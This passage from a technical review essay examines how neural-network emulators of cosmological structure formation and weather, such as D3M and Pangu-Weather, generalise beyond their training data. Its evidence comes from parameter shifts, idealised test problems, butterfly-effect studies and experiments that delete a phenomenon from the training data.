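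The release gave running times of 30 milliseconds for D3M, a couple of minutes for the existing fast method and about 300 hours for the most accurate simulations. It also described the training data as coming from one of the most accurate models available, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of FastPM as approximate. D3M had learned to reproduce a good fast simulator, so the 2.8% is not an error relative to a full simulation. This matters little for generalisation, since FastPM also responds to the two parameters.

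Whether the generalisation was mysterious depends on how much changing the parameters changed the task. The comparison with elephants implies that the network had to handle a new kind of object.

### A stronger or weaker start

Changing the primordial amplitude $A_s$ changed the inputs but not the task, which makes it a pure case of covariate shift. The size of the fluctuations is proportional to $\sqrt{A_s}$, so raising $A_s$ by a factor of 1.8 makes every displacement in the Zel'dovich field $\sqrt{1.8}\approx 1.34$ times as long. Lowering it to 0.2 times its value makes them $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$ times as long. The equations that then move the particles don't contain $A_s$, so FastPM would produce the same final field from a given Zel'dovich field whatever amplitude the input had come from.

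The inputs were also more familiar than the factor of 1.8 suggests. Initial fluctuations follow a bell curve, and a three-standard-deviation fluctuation in the high-amplitude universe would be a four-standard-deviation fluctuation in the training universes. Fluctuations that strong occur at roughly one point in 35,000, so the 262 million particles in the 8,000 training simulations would have included several thousand examples. This count overstates the familiarity somewhat, because neighbouring particles are not independent, and a whole neighbourhood in which everything is a third stronger is rarer than a single strong value. But for a mostly local rule, much of the high-amplitude universe resembles the more violent parts of the training universes, and the low-amplitude universe resembles their calmer parts, where the correct output is close to the input.

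### How much the matter density changes the rule

Matter density is a harder case because it does enter the equations. It affects the initial pattern of fluctuations, their growth since then, and how they depart from the Zel'dovich approximation. The first two effects are already in D3M's input, because the researchers computed the Zel'dovich field separately for each universe. D3M would have needed the matter density only to account for the third effect.

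Perturbation theory gives an estimate of the third effect. The 2LPT correction is proportional to a second-order growth factor, and *STEPSIC* (2026), which describes a program for setting up cosmological simulations, gives the standard approximation for a flat universe with a cosmological constant:

$$D_2\simeq-\frac{3}{7}\,\Omega_m^{-1/143}\,D^2$$

The exponent is so small that the factor $\Omega_m^{-1/143}$ barely changes with matter density. It is 1.016 at a density of 0.1, 1.008 at D3M's training value and 1.005 at 0.5. A network that learned the correction perfectly at the training value and applied it unchanged elsewhere would make it 0.8% too weak at 0.1 and 0.3% too strong at 0.5. Since the correction is only part of the displacement, this error would be too small to notice among D3M's actual errors of 2.5% and 3.8%. Even in an open universe without a cosmological constant, where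 the exponent is $-2/63$, the factor varies by only about 5% over the whole range. *Bayesian physical reconstruction of initial conditions from large scale structure surveys* (2012) uses the flat-universe formula in a method for inferring the early universe from maps of galaxies, and *The Bispectrum* gives both formulas and then treats the factor as 1.

This calculation can't be the whole explanation, because D3M was most useful exactly where second-order theory breaks down. A more general argument comes from Nusser and Colberg, in *The Ω Dependence in the Equations of Motion*, who rewrote the full equations with $\tau=\ln D$ in place of time, so that the clock runs on the growth of fluctuations. In these terms a particle obeys

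$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau}=\beta+\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\Omega}{f^2}\,(g-\beta)$$

where $\beta$ is its velocity measured against the new clock, $g$ is the suitably scaled pull of gravity, $\Omega$ is the matter density at that moment and $f$ is the growth rate. The cosmological parameters appear explicitly only in the ratio $\Omega/f^2$. In flat universes $f$ is close to $\Omega^{5/9}$, which makes the ratio today about 1.08 for a matter density of 0.5, 1.14 for D3M's training value and 1.29 for 0.1.

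Those differences are larger than the ones at second order, but two things reduce their effect. The ratio multiplies $g-\beta$, which is zero while the Zel'dovich approximation holds, and matter made up a larger share of every universe in the past. A flat universe with a matter density of 0.1 today had a matter density of 0.88 when it was a quarter of its present size, and its ratio was then about 1.01. *Memory of Initial Conditions in Gravitational Clustering* concludes that nearly all the information about these parameters is in the linear growth factor. According to *Angular averaged consistency relations of large-scale structures* (2013), the approximation also applies to the paths of individual particles, so it doesn't require that streams of matter have never crossed.

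Nusser and Colberg also ran a nearly ideal control for D3M. They simulated two universes with the same initial conditions, one with a matter density of 1 and an open one with a density of 0.29, and stopped both at the same level of linear growth. On large scales the results were very similar. Clusters had denser centres in the low-density universe, but the difference mostly disappeared when the density was averaged over regions slightly larger than a cluster. D3M's particles start about 19 million light-years apart, so even a large cluster contains fewer than a hundred of them. Many of the effects of changing the matter density would therefore be too small for D3M to resolve.

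D3M's success is therefore much less surprising, because its input contained the main effects of both parameters and the rule it had to learn was nearly the same in every universe in the test. A matter density of 0.5, for example, is about 26 standard deviations from the value measured by the Planck satellite, according to Scoggins, Ho and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the Universe*, but it was a fairly modest change for this task. A universe with a different law of gravity would be a better test of whether D3M can succeed at something unlike its training, but He and colleagues did not try one.

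### What the input does not explain

A nearly universal rule makes it possible for one network to work in all these universes, but training may not find it. The 8,000 training simulations shared a single power spectrum, so fluctuations of different sizes always occurred in the same proportions. A network could have relied on those proportions, scored just as well on the ordinary test, and failed when they changed. D3M's small errors at matter densities of 0.1 and 0.5 suggest that it mostly didn't rely on them, and the argument from the input field doesn't explain why.

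Later networks trained on a single universe did learn some features specific to it. *Fast and Accurate Non-Linear Predictions of Universes with Deep Learning* (Alves de Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with full N-body simulations in place of FastPM. The team trained a network on 180 simulations with 512³ particles each, all with the same cosmological parameters, and tested it in universes where five parameters differed at once. It was more accurate than COLA, a fast simulator that explicitly uses the new parameters. But the team claimed that it generalised very well only to universes in which ordinary matter makes up a low share of all matter. That share was 15% in the training simulations, and 8%, 9% and 38% in the three test universes they present in detail.

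Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) identified a likely reason in *Field Level Neural Network Emulator for Cosmological N-body Simulations*. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the power spectrum, and its shape depends on the share of ordinary matter. A network they trained at one setting had only one example of this shape in its training data, so it made a distinct error at the ripple's scale when the share was different. The effect is small, but the network relied on resemblance to its training data where a general rule would have done better. In *Simple lessons from complex learning*, Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022) examined the same question by testing a related network on isolated spheres and plane waves.

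### Training across many universes

The main emulator in the later paper *Field Level Neural Network Emulator* was trained on 1,757 universes instead of one. Each had its own values of five parameters, with matter densities between 0.1 and 0.5. The emulator receives the matter density as an extra input, which rescales the network's filters at every layer. Jamieson and colleagues left out the other four parameters because, they reasoned, these affect only the Zel'dovich field, not the later clustering. So by 2022 a group that included Ho and Yin Li, who had both worked on D3M, was basing its design on the explanation that the input field already carries the effects of these parameters.

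They compared this emulator with its single-universe twin, which had the same architecture but no input for the matter density. The twin's errors depended much more strongly on the parameters. Even in a universe close to the one it was trained on, its clusters were slightly less accurate, which fits with Nusser and Colberg's finding that the matter density is most important in dense regions. But the main emulator both received the matter density and trained on far more varied input fields, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. An emulator trained on all 1,757 universes without the extra input would show which mattered more.

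Jamieson and colleagues also tested the emulator on six universes whose initial fluctuations did not follow a bell curve, although those in all the training data did. The errors were indistinguishable from those in an ordinary universe. The team described this as "unsurprising", since the training data covered an enormous range of local densities and the physics of clustering was the same. They also made only a small change to the primordial gravitational potential. Its typical size is about one part in 100,000, and at that size the alteration changes it by only around one part in a thousand. They proposed adding new inputs and retraining the emulator for new physics that does affect later clustering, such as massive neutrinos, curved space or a dark energy that varies with time.

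An emulator trained across a range of parameters mostly interpolates when tested on new ones, but its accuracy can still fall near the edges of that range. Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Field-level Emulation of Cosmic Structure Formation with Cosmology and Redshift Dependence*, extended the emulator to earlier times and tested it at four extreme combinations of matter density and present-day clustering strength. In the universe with high density and weak clustering, the fluctuations on the largest scales were too weak by less than 1%. They attributed this to the small number of training universes nearby and took it as a sign of the emulator's limits in extrapolation. The largest errors occurred in universes with low density and strong clustering, mainly because particles inside clusters move almost chaotically and are hard to predict.

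Newer designs build in even more of the known physics. In *Emulating Cosmic Structure Formation with a Lagrangian Neural Cellular Automaton*, Jacobus, Tucci and Philcox (2026) compute the Zel'dovich motion exactly and use a network only for the remaining acceleration. The network applies one local rule to every particle at each of many time steps and has about a thousand times fewer learned numbers than comparable emulators. Jacobus and colleagues argue that emulators with built-in physics generalise better across cosmological parameters because the physics already supplies the dominant scaling, while purely data-driven emulators often struggle where training examples are sparse. Their emulator was also trained on a range of universes, so its percent-level accuracy is not by itself evidence that the design extrapolates.

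### Boxes larger than the training boxes

Galaxy surveys cover much larger volumes than the simulations in these training sets. Scoggins and colleagues took the 2022 emulator, trained on cubes nearly 5 billion light-years across, and applied it without retraining to cubes three times as wide. They ran full N-body simulations of eight such universes for comparison. The larger cubes contain waves longer than any in the training data, and they have 27 times the volume in which rare structures can occur. The emulator computes each particle's displacement from a surrounding region roughly 900 million light-years across, which is too small to contain a whole long wave.

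The emulator's matter power spectrum was within about 2% of the simulations' at all scales. A more direct test used the squeezed bispectrum, which measures how the strength of small-scale clustering varies along a much longer wave. For most universes the error stayed below 2% even when the long wave extended well beyond the emulator's field of view. It rose to about 5% for the longest waves at high matter density. The emulator needed less than 10 hours of processor time per universe, while the N-body simulation took about 9,000.

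Scoggins and colleagues wrote that they could not be sure the emulator would succeed, but there were good reasons to expect it. The emulator applies the same rule everywhere, and its network only adds a correction to the Zel'dovich field, which already contains the long waves. Within the network's field of view, a very long wave looks like a region slightly denser or emptier than average, and the training data included many such regions.

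The worst errors were on small scales. At the centres of clusters and other dense clumps, the emulator's density was less than half the correct value, with the missing particles spread further out. It also produced 10% to 20% too many clumps above a certain mass. Both problems tended to be worse in universes with low matter density. The size of the box is probably not the cause, since Jamieson and colleagues had found a similar excess of small clumps in boxes of the training size.

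## Idealised problems with known answers

The tests of D3M changed a universe's parameters, but every test universe still had clusters, filaments and voids like those in the training data. Researchers can reduce this resemblance by giving an emulator a problem much simpler than anything it was trained on, such as one dense sphere in an otherwise uniform universe, or one low-pressure system in an otherwise steady atmosphere. Physicists already check simulators with such problems because they know the answer from theory, sometimes exactly. Remembering similar cases would help an emulator little, since the training data contain hardly any. However, a simple input may still consist of familiar parts, so it matters which parts the training data contained.

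### Spheres and plane waves

In *Simple lessons from complex learning*, Jamieson and colleagues trained a relative of D3M on 180 full N-body simulations, all with the same cosmological parameters. The network receives the Zel'dovich field and adds a correction to it. Every training simulation started from a Gaussian random field, in which waves of all lengths and directions overlap at random. The researchers tested the network on inputs that contained a single sphere, one wave or two waves.

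A sphere slightly denser than its surroundings contracts under its own gravity, and an emptier one expands. Until particles cross one another's paths, a single equation gives the sphere's density exactly. Jamieson and colleagues tested the network on 24 spheres, labelling each by its linear overdensity, the excess density it would have today if it had kept growing at the rate for small fluctuations. At a linear overdensity of 1, the textbook solution for a universe containing only matter gives a final density of about 4.7 times the average. The Zel'dovich field, which is the network's input, gives 3.4, so the network could not pass this test by leaving its input unchanged.

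The network was accurate for linear overdensities between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, Jamieson and colleagues report a small deviation, which they attribute to the sphere's sharp edge. The network blurred the edge, and agreement improved when they measured only the inner 80% of the radius. Close to collapse, the error may be larger than they suggest. They give a final density of about 20 for a linear overdensity of 1.55, but the textbook solution gives nearly 90. Density rises very steeply at that stage, so a sphere with an initial overdensity only 11% lower would end at about 20.

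The single waves were longitudinal, so particles move back and forth along the direction in which the wave varies, compressing matter in some places and thinning it in others. For waves along one axis of the box, the network's amplitudes were within 1% of the simulation's when up to eight wavelengths fitted across the box, and within 3% at sixteen. It made shorter waves too strong. The researchers also varied the strength of the sixteen-wavelength wave from 0.1 to 8, on a scale where particles begin to cross at 1. The network, the simulation and the theory agreed well from 0.5 to 2, including for some waves past crossing. The network's results were about 6% above the simulation's for the weakest waves, and also too high for the strongest.

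The single-wave test is easier than it looks, because the Zel'dovich approximation is exact for a single wave. A network that added no correction to it would match the theory perfectly. But this network had not been trained on single waves, and its training data always required corrections. To do well, it had to make a correction that depended on the presence of other waves and nearly vanished without them.

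Pairs of waves are more demanding because they produce new waves. If the original waves have wave vectors $\mathbf{k}_1$ and $\mathbf{k}_2$, the strongest new ones have wave vectors $\mathbf{k}_1+\mathbf{k}_2$ and $\mathbf{k}_1-\mathbf{k}_2$, and second-order perturbation theory makes their source proportional to

$$1-\frac{(\mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{k}_2)^2}{k_1^2k_2^2}=\sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Parallel waves produce nothing new, and waves at right angles produce the most. The network reproduced the overall pattern of new waves, and it predicted the amplitudes of the strongest ones accurately over a middle range of scales. It made them too weak when the second wave was longer than the region from which the network computes each displacement. It also exaggerated the higher-order waves, though these were at least a hundred times weaker than the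 original pair.

Perturbation theory builds up the final state of a universe from interactions between waves, first in pairs, then in triples, and so on. A random field contains an enormous number of pairs, and the training loss measured only how closely their combined effect matched the simulation. The network's success on isolated pairs is therefore good evidence that it had approximated the interaction itself, rather than only its total effect in a typical universe.

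### A wave that should not grow

Jamieson and colleagues then tried transverse waves, in which particles move sideways, like points on a shaken rope. A small sideways shift does not compress the matter, so gravity has nothing to amplify. The equations for the amplitudes of the two types of wave differ by one term:

$$A_\parallel''+\left(2+\frac{H'}{H}\right)A_\parallel'=\frac{3}{2}\,\Omega_m A_\parallel,\qquad A_\perp''+\left(2+\frac{H'}{H}\right)A_\perp'=0$$

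Here $A_\parallel$ is the longitudinal amplitude, $A_\perp$ the transverse amplitude, $H$ the expansion rate and $\Omega_m$ matter's share of the energy density at the time. Primes denote derivatives with respect to the logarithm of the universe's size. The term on the right of the first equation is the pull of gravity. Transverse waves lack this term, so the expansion of the universe slows their motion until the displacement is constant. Cosmologists therefore usually leave them out of simulations, and the training data contained none.

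In the N-body simulation, the transverse wave settled to a nearly constant amplitude, as theory predicts. The network made the wave grow exactly as a longitudinal one would, and it added waves that should not exist, including longitudinal ones. Jamieson and colleagues had expected a poor result, and they write that the model "fails completely" on these inputs.

This failure is informative because gravity applies to transverse waves too. Anyone who knew that matter attracts matter could calculate from the same displacements that the density had barely changed, and conclude that the wave would not grow. But every displacement in the training data came with a compression, so a rule that displacements grow would have fitted those data as well as a rule that compressions grow. The network's behaviour on this test matched the first rule. As with the repeating wave on the rod, more of the same kind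 of data would not have separated the two rules, but simulations containing transverse waves could have.

### One disturbance in a steady atmosphere

Weather has few exact solutions, but theory and observation establish how certain disturbances should develop. Hakim and Masanam used four of them to test Pangu-Weather. They needed a background that stayed still, so they subtracted the change that the emulator would make to an undisturbed average atmosphere:

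$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\left[N(\bar x)-\bar x\right]+f$$

In this formula, $N$ is one step of Pangu-Weather, $\bar x$ is the seasonal average and $f$ is an optional heat source. If the atmosphere starts at $\bar x$ and $f$ is zero, it stays there, so anything that develops comes from the disturbance.

The first experiment tested how heat in the tropics affects weather elsewhere. Hakim and Masanam warmed the air over a wide region near the equator, centred on Indonesia, by 0.1 °C per day. Classical theory predicts winds converging along the equator and a rotating circulation in each hemisphere to the west of the heating. It also predicts a train of large waves travelling towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced all of these, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere. By day 20 the waves had shifted the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which lies in the middle of the troposphere, by more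 than 100 metres.

The next experiment started with a trough of low pressure high above the western Pacific, where winter storms often begin. Such storms draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. As expected, a surface cyclone formed east of the trough and by day four lay almost directly beneath it, as in a mature storm. Further disturbances developed to the east and west. The same experiment in summer conditions produced much weaker cyclones.

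The third experiment tested geostrophic adjustment. Outside the tropics, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the pressure force nearly balances the Coriolis effect, the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Hakim and Masanam upset this balance by lowering the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 metres without changing the wind or temperature. Air should then rush towards the low and gradually turn until it flows around it. In Pangu-Weather's forecast, the air was moving inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. This timing is plausible at 40°N, where a Foucault pendulum takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn. On the equator the air turned more slowly and flowed straight towards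 the centre of the low.

The last experiment started with a weak low in the tropical Atlantic. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, but deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. The storms followed the usual track to the north-west, and the stronger ones veered further north, as theory predicts. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a disturbance that had grown rapidly in moist air died away.

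These experiments differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Hakim and Masanam derived the Pacific trough and the Atlantic lows statistically from ERA5, so the disturbances resembled many in the training data, although the calm background did not. The unbalanced low is much less familiar. An emulator that moved any odd state towards the nearest familiar one would probably have added a circular wind at once. It is harder to see why it would produce an inward wind that turned at about the right speed, especially since Pangu-Weather uses separately trained networks for steps of one, three and six hours.

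The study's main weakness is that agreement was mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not run them in a physics-based model for comparison. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) makes such a comparison for another emulator, FuXi. The researchers searched for the small initial changes that would most alter a tropical cyclone forecast over five days, then made the same changes in the physics-based model WRF. The changes grew rapidly in both models and had more effect than the alternatives they tried. The test is demanding because a search for the most influential changes would tend to find any unphysical sensitivity in the emulator.

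Another recent test replaces part of a forecast with the truth. Temperature and wind constrain each other in the real atmosphere, so correcting one should also improve the other. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, inserted ERA5 temperatures or winds into four emulators and measured the effect on the other variables. The impact was 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora and 42.6% for FourCastNet, but only 20.5% for GraphCast. GraphCast also became unstable when they inserted ERA5 temperatures at all 37 levels, but leaving out 11 stratospheric levels fixed this.

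Emulators can also gradually lose the balance between wind and pressure that Pangu-Weather restored in six hours. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather's winds and pressures became less consistent as forecasts grew longer. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) measured excess imbalance after ten days at 1.8 metres per second for Pangu-Weather, 2.1 for GraphCast and 29 for FuXi, compared with 0.2 for the European Centre's physics-based model. NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a network for the rest, had slightly too little imbalance. FuXi's result is surprising given how well its sensitive changes carried over to WRF. An emulator can evidently respond realistically to a disturbance in some respects and still violate a basic physical relationship.

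### The missing butterfly effect

Among problems with known answers, weather emulators fail most clearly on the growth of very small errors. Physics-based models and theory agree that tiny errors in the starting state grow much faster than large ones. They grow first in thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, until even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it implies that better measurements bring diminishing returns.

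Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather against the physics-based model ICON. They ran groups of forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as present-day measurement errors, and other groups in which the differences were a thousand times smaller. To measure how far the forecasts in a group had drifted apart, they used the difference kinetic energy,

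$$\mathrm{DKE}=\mathrm{var}(u)+\mathrm{var}(v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the east–west and north–south winds and the variance is taken across the group. With realistic errors, Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved similarly after the first day. With the tiny errors, the energy in Pangu-Weather's forecasts grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days and ended about five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Small errors grew in Pangu-Weather at almost the same rate as large ones, so each tenfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about the same number of days, with no limit.

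Selz and Craig didn't find this very surprising, because nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly. Observing it would require two nearly identical Earths, and reanalyses such as ERA5 are far too inaccurate to substitute for them. Pangu-Weather could therefore learn from its training data how errors of the present size grow, but not how errors much smaller than that grow. This probably matters little in practice for now. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if starting errors fell to 10–20% of their present size, though it may already matter in some weather situations.

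Newer emulators have not solved the problem. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the test on Pangu-Weather and five others (Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast). None of the six reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In the most detailed ICON simulation, the difference energy rose by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. GraphCast came closest to this growth and might have passed a test of growth rate alone. But Selz and Craig used six criteria, including whether the errors grew where it was raining, and GraphCast's errors were spread evenly across the map and looked like numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some rapid growth on graphics processors but lost it on ordinary ones, whereas a real property of the atmosphere would not depend on the hardware.

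Some emulators include randomness to produce a range of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of these, using 50 forecasts from each for one starting date. In all four, errors shifted towards larger scales over time, as they should, but the emulators reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. Chen and colleagues also checked whether kinetic energy moved from smaller to larger scales, as the theory of nearly two-dimensional turbulence predicts. The three purely learned emulators had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not show this transfer. The stochastic version of NeuralGCM did show it, probably because it solves the equations for large-scale motion.

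### Faithful to the data or to the atmosphere

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the missing butterfly effect in more detail in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They attribute it to coarse-graining, the removal of small and fast processes from the training data. To test this, they trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss on different versions of data from a simple chaotic system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals predicted those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Networks that received every variable at every time step showed rapid error growth resembling the real effect, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

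Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps, run on its own, showed rapid growth of small errors but was useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this is the true butterfly effect, since the growth did not reliably occur in areas of rain and the emulator produced too much variation at the smallest scales. Still, the result weakens the suggestion that the architecture or loss function prevents networks from learning rapid error growth.

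Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so physical equations run in reverse soon become unstable. The network still gave useful results 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that an emulator trained on coarse data learns a smoother system, in which errors grow more slowly and time is easier to reverse. They reject the idea that emulators learn weather the way one could learn a video, which plays equally well in both directions. They do so partly because of tests like Hakim and Masanam's, and partly because backward skill disappeared when they trained networks on complete data from the simple system.

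If they are right, the emulators' lack of a butterfly effect comes partly from learning their data well, because the dynamics in the data differ from the atmosphere's. This would reassure someone who wants a ten-day forecast, but not someone using an emulator to study the limits of prediction.

### General principles or familiar interactions

Jamieson and colleagues concluded that their network had "inferred general physical principles" from its training data. A narrower reading is that it had learned the interactions present in those data and could apply them in new combinations. Both readings fit the results for spheres and pairs of waves, which are hard to explain as memorisation of similar universes. The results for transverse waves favour the narrower reading, because a network that had learned a general principle of gravity would have predicted them correctly.

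Transverse waves die away in the real universe and cosmologists have no need to emulate them, so the test result matters little for the emulator's use as a tool. It still counts against the claim about general principles, which has to cover cases that the training data left out. The disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests, because Jamieson and colleagues themselves say that the network learned how growing longitudinal waves interact but not the interactions that involve decaying waves.

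Pangu-Weather is harder to judge because ERA5 contains so many processes at once. Hakim and Masanam conclude that it "encodes realistic physics in all experiments", and their geostrophic adjustment test is the best support for this. But real weather constantly drifts slightly out of balance and returns to it, so the training data probably contained many weaker examples of the same adjustment. Their experiment without moisture is also ambiguous, because an emulator that had learned only that dry lows rarely become hurricanes would have given the same result. Real hurricanes die in dry air because they lose the heat released by condensation, but Pangu-Weather does not calculate that heat explicitly, and Hakim and Masanam describe what it learned as an association between water vapour and storm development.

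On the narrower reading, an emulator that has learned the individual interactions can still handle combinations of them that never occurred in training, including ones much simpler than any real universe or weather system. But it should fail when an interaction is missing from the training data, or when two physically distinct things always occur together there, as displacement and compression did for Jamieson and colleagues. They did not retrain their network with transverse waves included, which would have shown how many examples it needed to distinguish the two.

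## Experiments that remove a phenomenon from the training data

Nobody knows how many weak examples of geostrophic adjustment ERA5 contains, so it is hard to say how much the unbalanced low differed from Pangu-Weather's training data. Researchers can reduce this doubt by deleting every example of a phenomenon from the training data and training a new emulator on the rest.

Removing a phenomenon from the training data lets the experimenter control what the emulator learns from. This gives stronger evidence than a good forecast of one unusual storm, which could be luck or could depend on a precedent that nobody noticed. A single bad forecast is also ambiguous, since the starting data may have been poor or the emulator weak in general. A second emulator with the same design, trained on all the data, shows whether the event was predictable at all. If only the second emulator succeeds, the missing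 data are responsible for the first one's failure. However, the rule for deciding what to delete may leave behind fragments or early stages of the phenomenon, which would weaken the test.

### A chaotic flow that turns smooth

Shokar, Haynes and Kerswell (2025), in *Deep Learning of the Evolution Operator Enables Forecasting of Out-of-Training Dynamics*, used two chaotic systems that are cheap to simulate. One is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation,

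$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=-u\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}-\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial y^2}-\frac{\partial^4 u}{\partial y^4}$$

where $u$ is a single quantity that varies along a line of length $L$, with the ends joined to form a loop. The last two terms make a small wave of wavelength $2\pi/k$ grow at the rate $k^2-k^4$. Waves longer than $2\pi$ therefore grow, shorter ones die out, and a wavelength of about 8.9 grows fastest. The first term passes energy from the growing waves to the dying ones, which keeps $u$ from growing forever. If the line is long enough, the result is chaos, with steep gradients called kinks that form and merge.

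At $L=56$ the chaos can suddenly stop, leaving a stable wave with seven evenly spaced kinks. This change from chaotic to smooth flow is called relaminarisation. Shokar and colleagues wanted to know whether an emulator could predict it after training only on chaos. They trained a transformer that takes $L$ as an input and uses the same rule at every point to compute each new value from a limited window of nearby values. The training data were 5,000 snapshots at $L=22$, followed by 500 at each of seven lengths between 22 and 200, excluding 56. The data also didn't include the start-up phase, in which tiny random fluctuations grow into chaos.

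The emulator predicted relaminarisation at the right time and settled into the correct wave. Its wave drifted slowly along the line, which increased the measured error even though a shifted wave is an equally valid solution. Shokar and colleagues illustrate this result with a single event.

The start-up test began with fluctuations more than a hundred times smaller than those in the training data. At that size the term $-u\,\partial u/\partial y$ is negligible, so the emulator had to reproduce the effect of the other two terms alone. It put the kinks in the right places and stayed accurate for about four Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time, roughly 21 time units here, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

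### Deleting kinks and transitions

Training data without relaminarisation could still contain similar patterns, such as stretches of evenly spaced kinks in chaotic flow at other lengths. Shokar and colleagues therefore trained new emulators at $L=56$ on more restricted data.

One emulator was trained on 5,000 snapshots, none with more than four kinks. In a rollout of 10,000 steps, it produced states with five or more, and its probabilities of gaining or losing a kink closely matched the simulator's. Another was trained on only 100 snapshots, which could have any number of kinks but excluded every change in that number and the 50 snapshots before each change. It still produced the missing transitions at about the right rates. Both emulators also predicted relaminarisation and the start-up phase.

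A hundred snapshots provide far more than a hundred training examples because, as on the heated rod, each of the roughly 140 grid points in a snapshot supplies an example of the same local rule, although neighbouring examples overlap. But locality can't be the whole explanation, because a fully connected network with one hidden layer, in which any point can influence any other, also predicted relaminarisation and start-up after training on chaos at $L=56$.

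Shokar and colleagues ran their main emulator at $L=400$, twice the longest line in its training data. Its error grew to roughly the size of the fluctuations themselves after about five Lyapunov times. They count this as extrapolation to a new parameter value, but $L$ doesn't appear in the equation. A longer line follows the same local rule, so the test is closer to running a cosmology emulator on a larger box. The emulator received $L$ as an input and could have learned a false dependence on it, but any such dependence was evidently small at $L=400$.

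A Fourier neural operator also predicted relaminarisation, but it gave implausible forecasts at $L=200$, a length in its training data. This failure came from the network's design rather than missing examples. The network could explicitly represent only 28 waves, the number that fits on the grid for $L=22$, but about 31 are unstable at $L=200$.

### Jets on a beta plane

The other system is beta-plane turbulence, a simplified model of the atmosphere or ocean. The beta plane is a flat surface on which the Coriolis effect strengthens steadily towards the north, as it does on a rotating planet. Turbulence on it organises itself into jets, bands of fast east–west flow. Occasionally two jets merge or a new one forms.

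Shokar and colleagues simulated two layers of fluid on a grid of 128 by 128 points. They trained the emulator only on states with exactly three jets, leaving out all transitions. Each emulator step covered ten days, which took the simulator 240 steps. The emulator correctly predicted a merger after about 100 days and a new jet after about 200, then diverged from the simulation, as any forecast of a chaotic system eventually does. Its transition probabilities were again close to the simulator's.

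Shokar and colleagues conjecture that the emulators learned the evolution operator well enough for it to hold in states they were not trained on. An operator can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. Their example is the logistic map, $x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$. Its graph is a parabola, which any three points determine, yet applying the map repeatedly can produce chaos. On this view, the training data can omit a phenomenon if they cover enough of the system's possible states to determine the rule. Shokar and colleagues note that their systems have relatively few degrees of freedom and their data contain no noise.

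### How near the training data must come

In an earlier deletion experiment, *Can neural networks predict dynamics they have never seen?*, Pershin, Beaume and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified model that describes the flow between two walls with nine numbers. Turbulence in this model can last a long time but eventually decays into smooth, or laminar, flow. They trained echo state networks, a kind of reservoir computer, on stretches of turbulence that ended before the decay.

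The networks predicted the decay anyway, with realistic timing. At a Reynolds number of 300 (a measure of inertia relative to friction), the characteristic lifetime of the turbulence was 2,089 time units in the networks' predictions and 2,161 in the simulations. At 250, the lifetimes were 734 and 835. A network also estimated fairly well how strong a disturbance must be to make laminar flow turbulent, though it made the laminar flow slightly too stable.

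Pershin and colleagues then trained networks on different stretches of turbulence. In some stretches, the flow makes a large excursion towards the laminar state before returning to full turbulence. A network trained without such an excursion never produced laminar flow. A network trained with a small part of one in its data produced unstable laminar flow, and one trained with a larger part produced stable laminar flow. The networks could therefore produce laminar flow without being trained on it, but only if the training data came near it.

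Experiments with Lorenz's convection model, whose trajectories form two lobes, agree. *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) describes networks trained on only one lobe. Their estimates of how each variable responds to small changes in the others became steadily worse towards the second lobe. Shokar and colleagues themselves cite *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems* (Scher and Messori, 2019) as a case in which training on one local region failed.

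### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a full weather emulator, NVIDIA's FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. Gray swans are events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers made artificial ones by deleting strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data.

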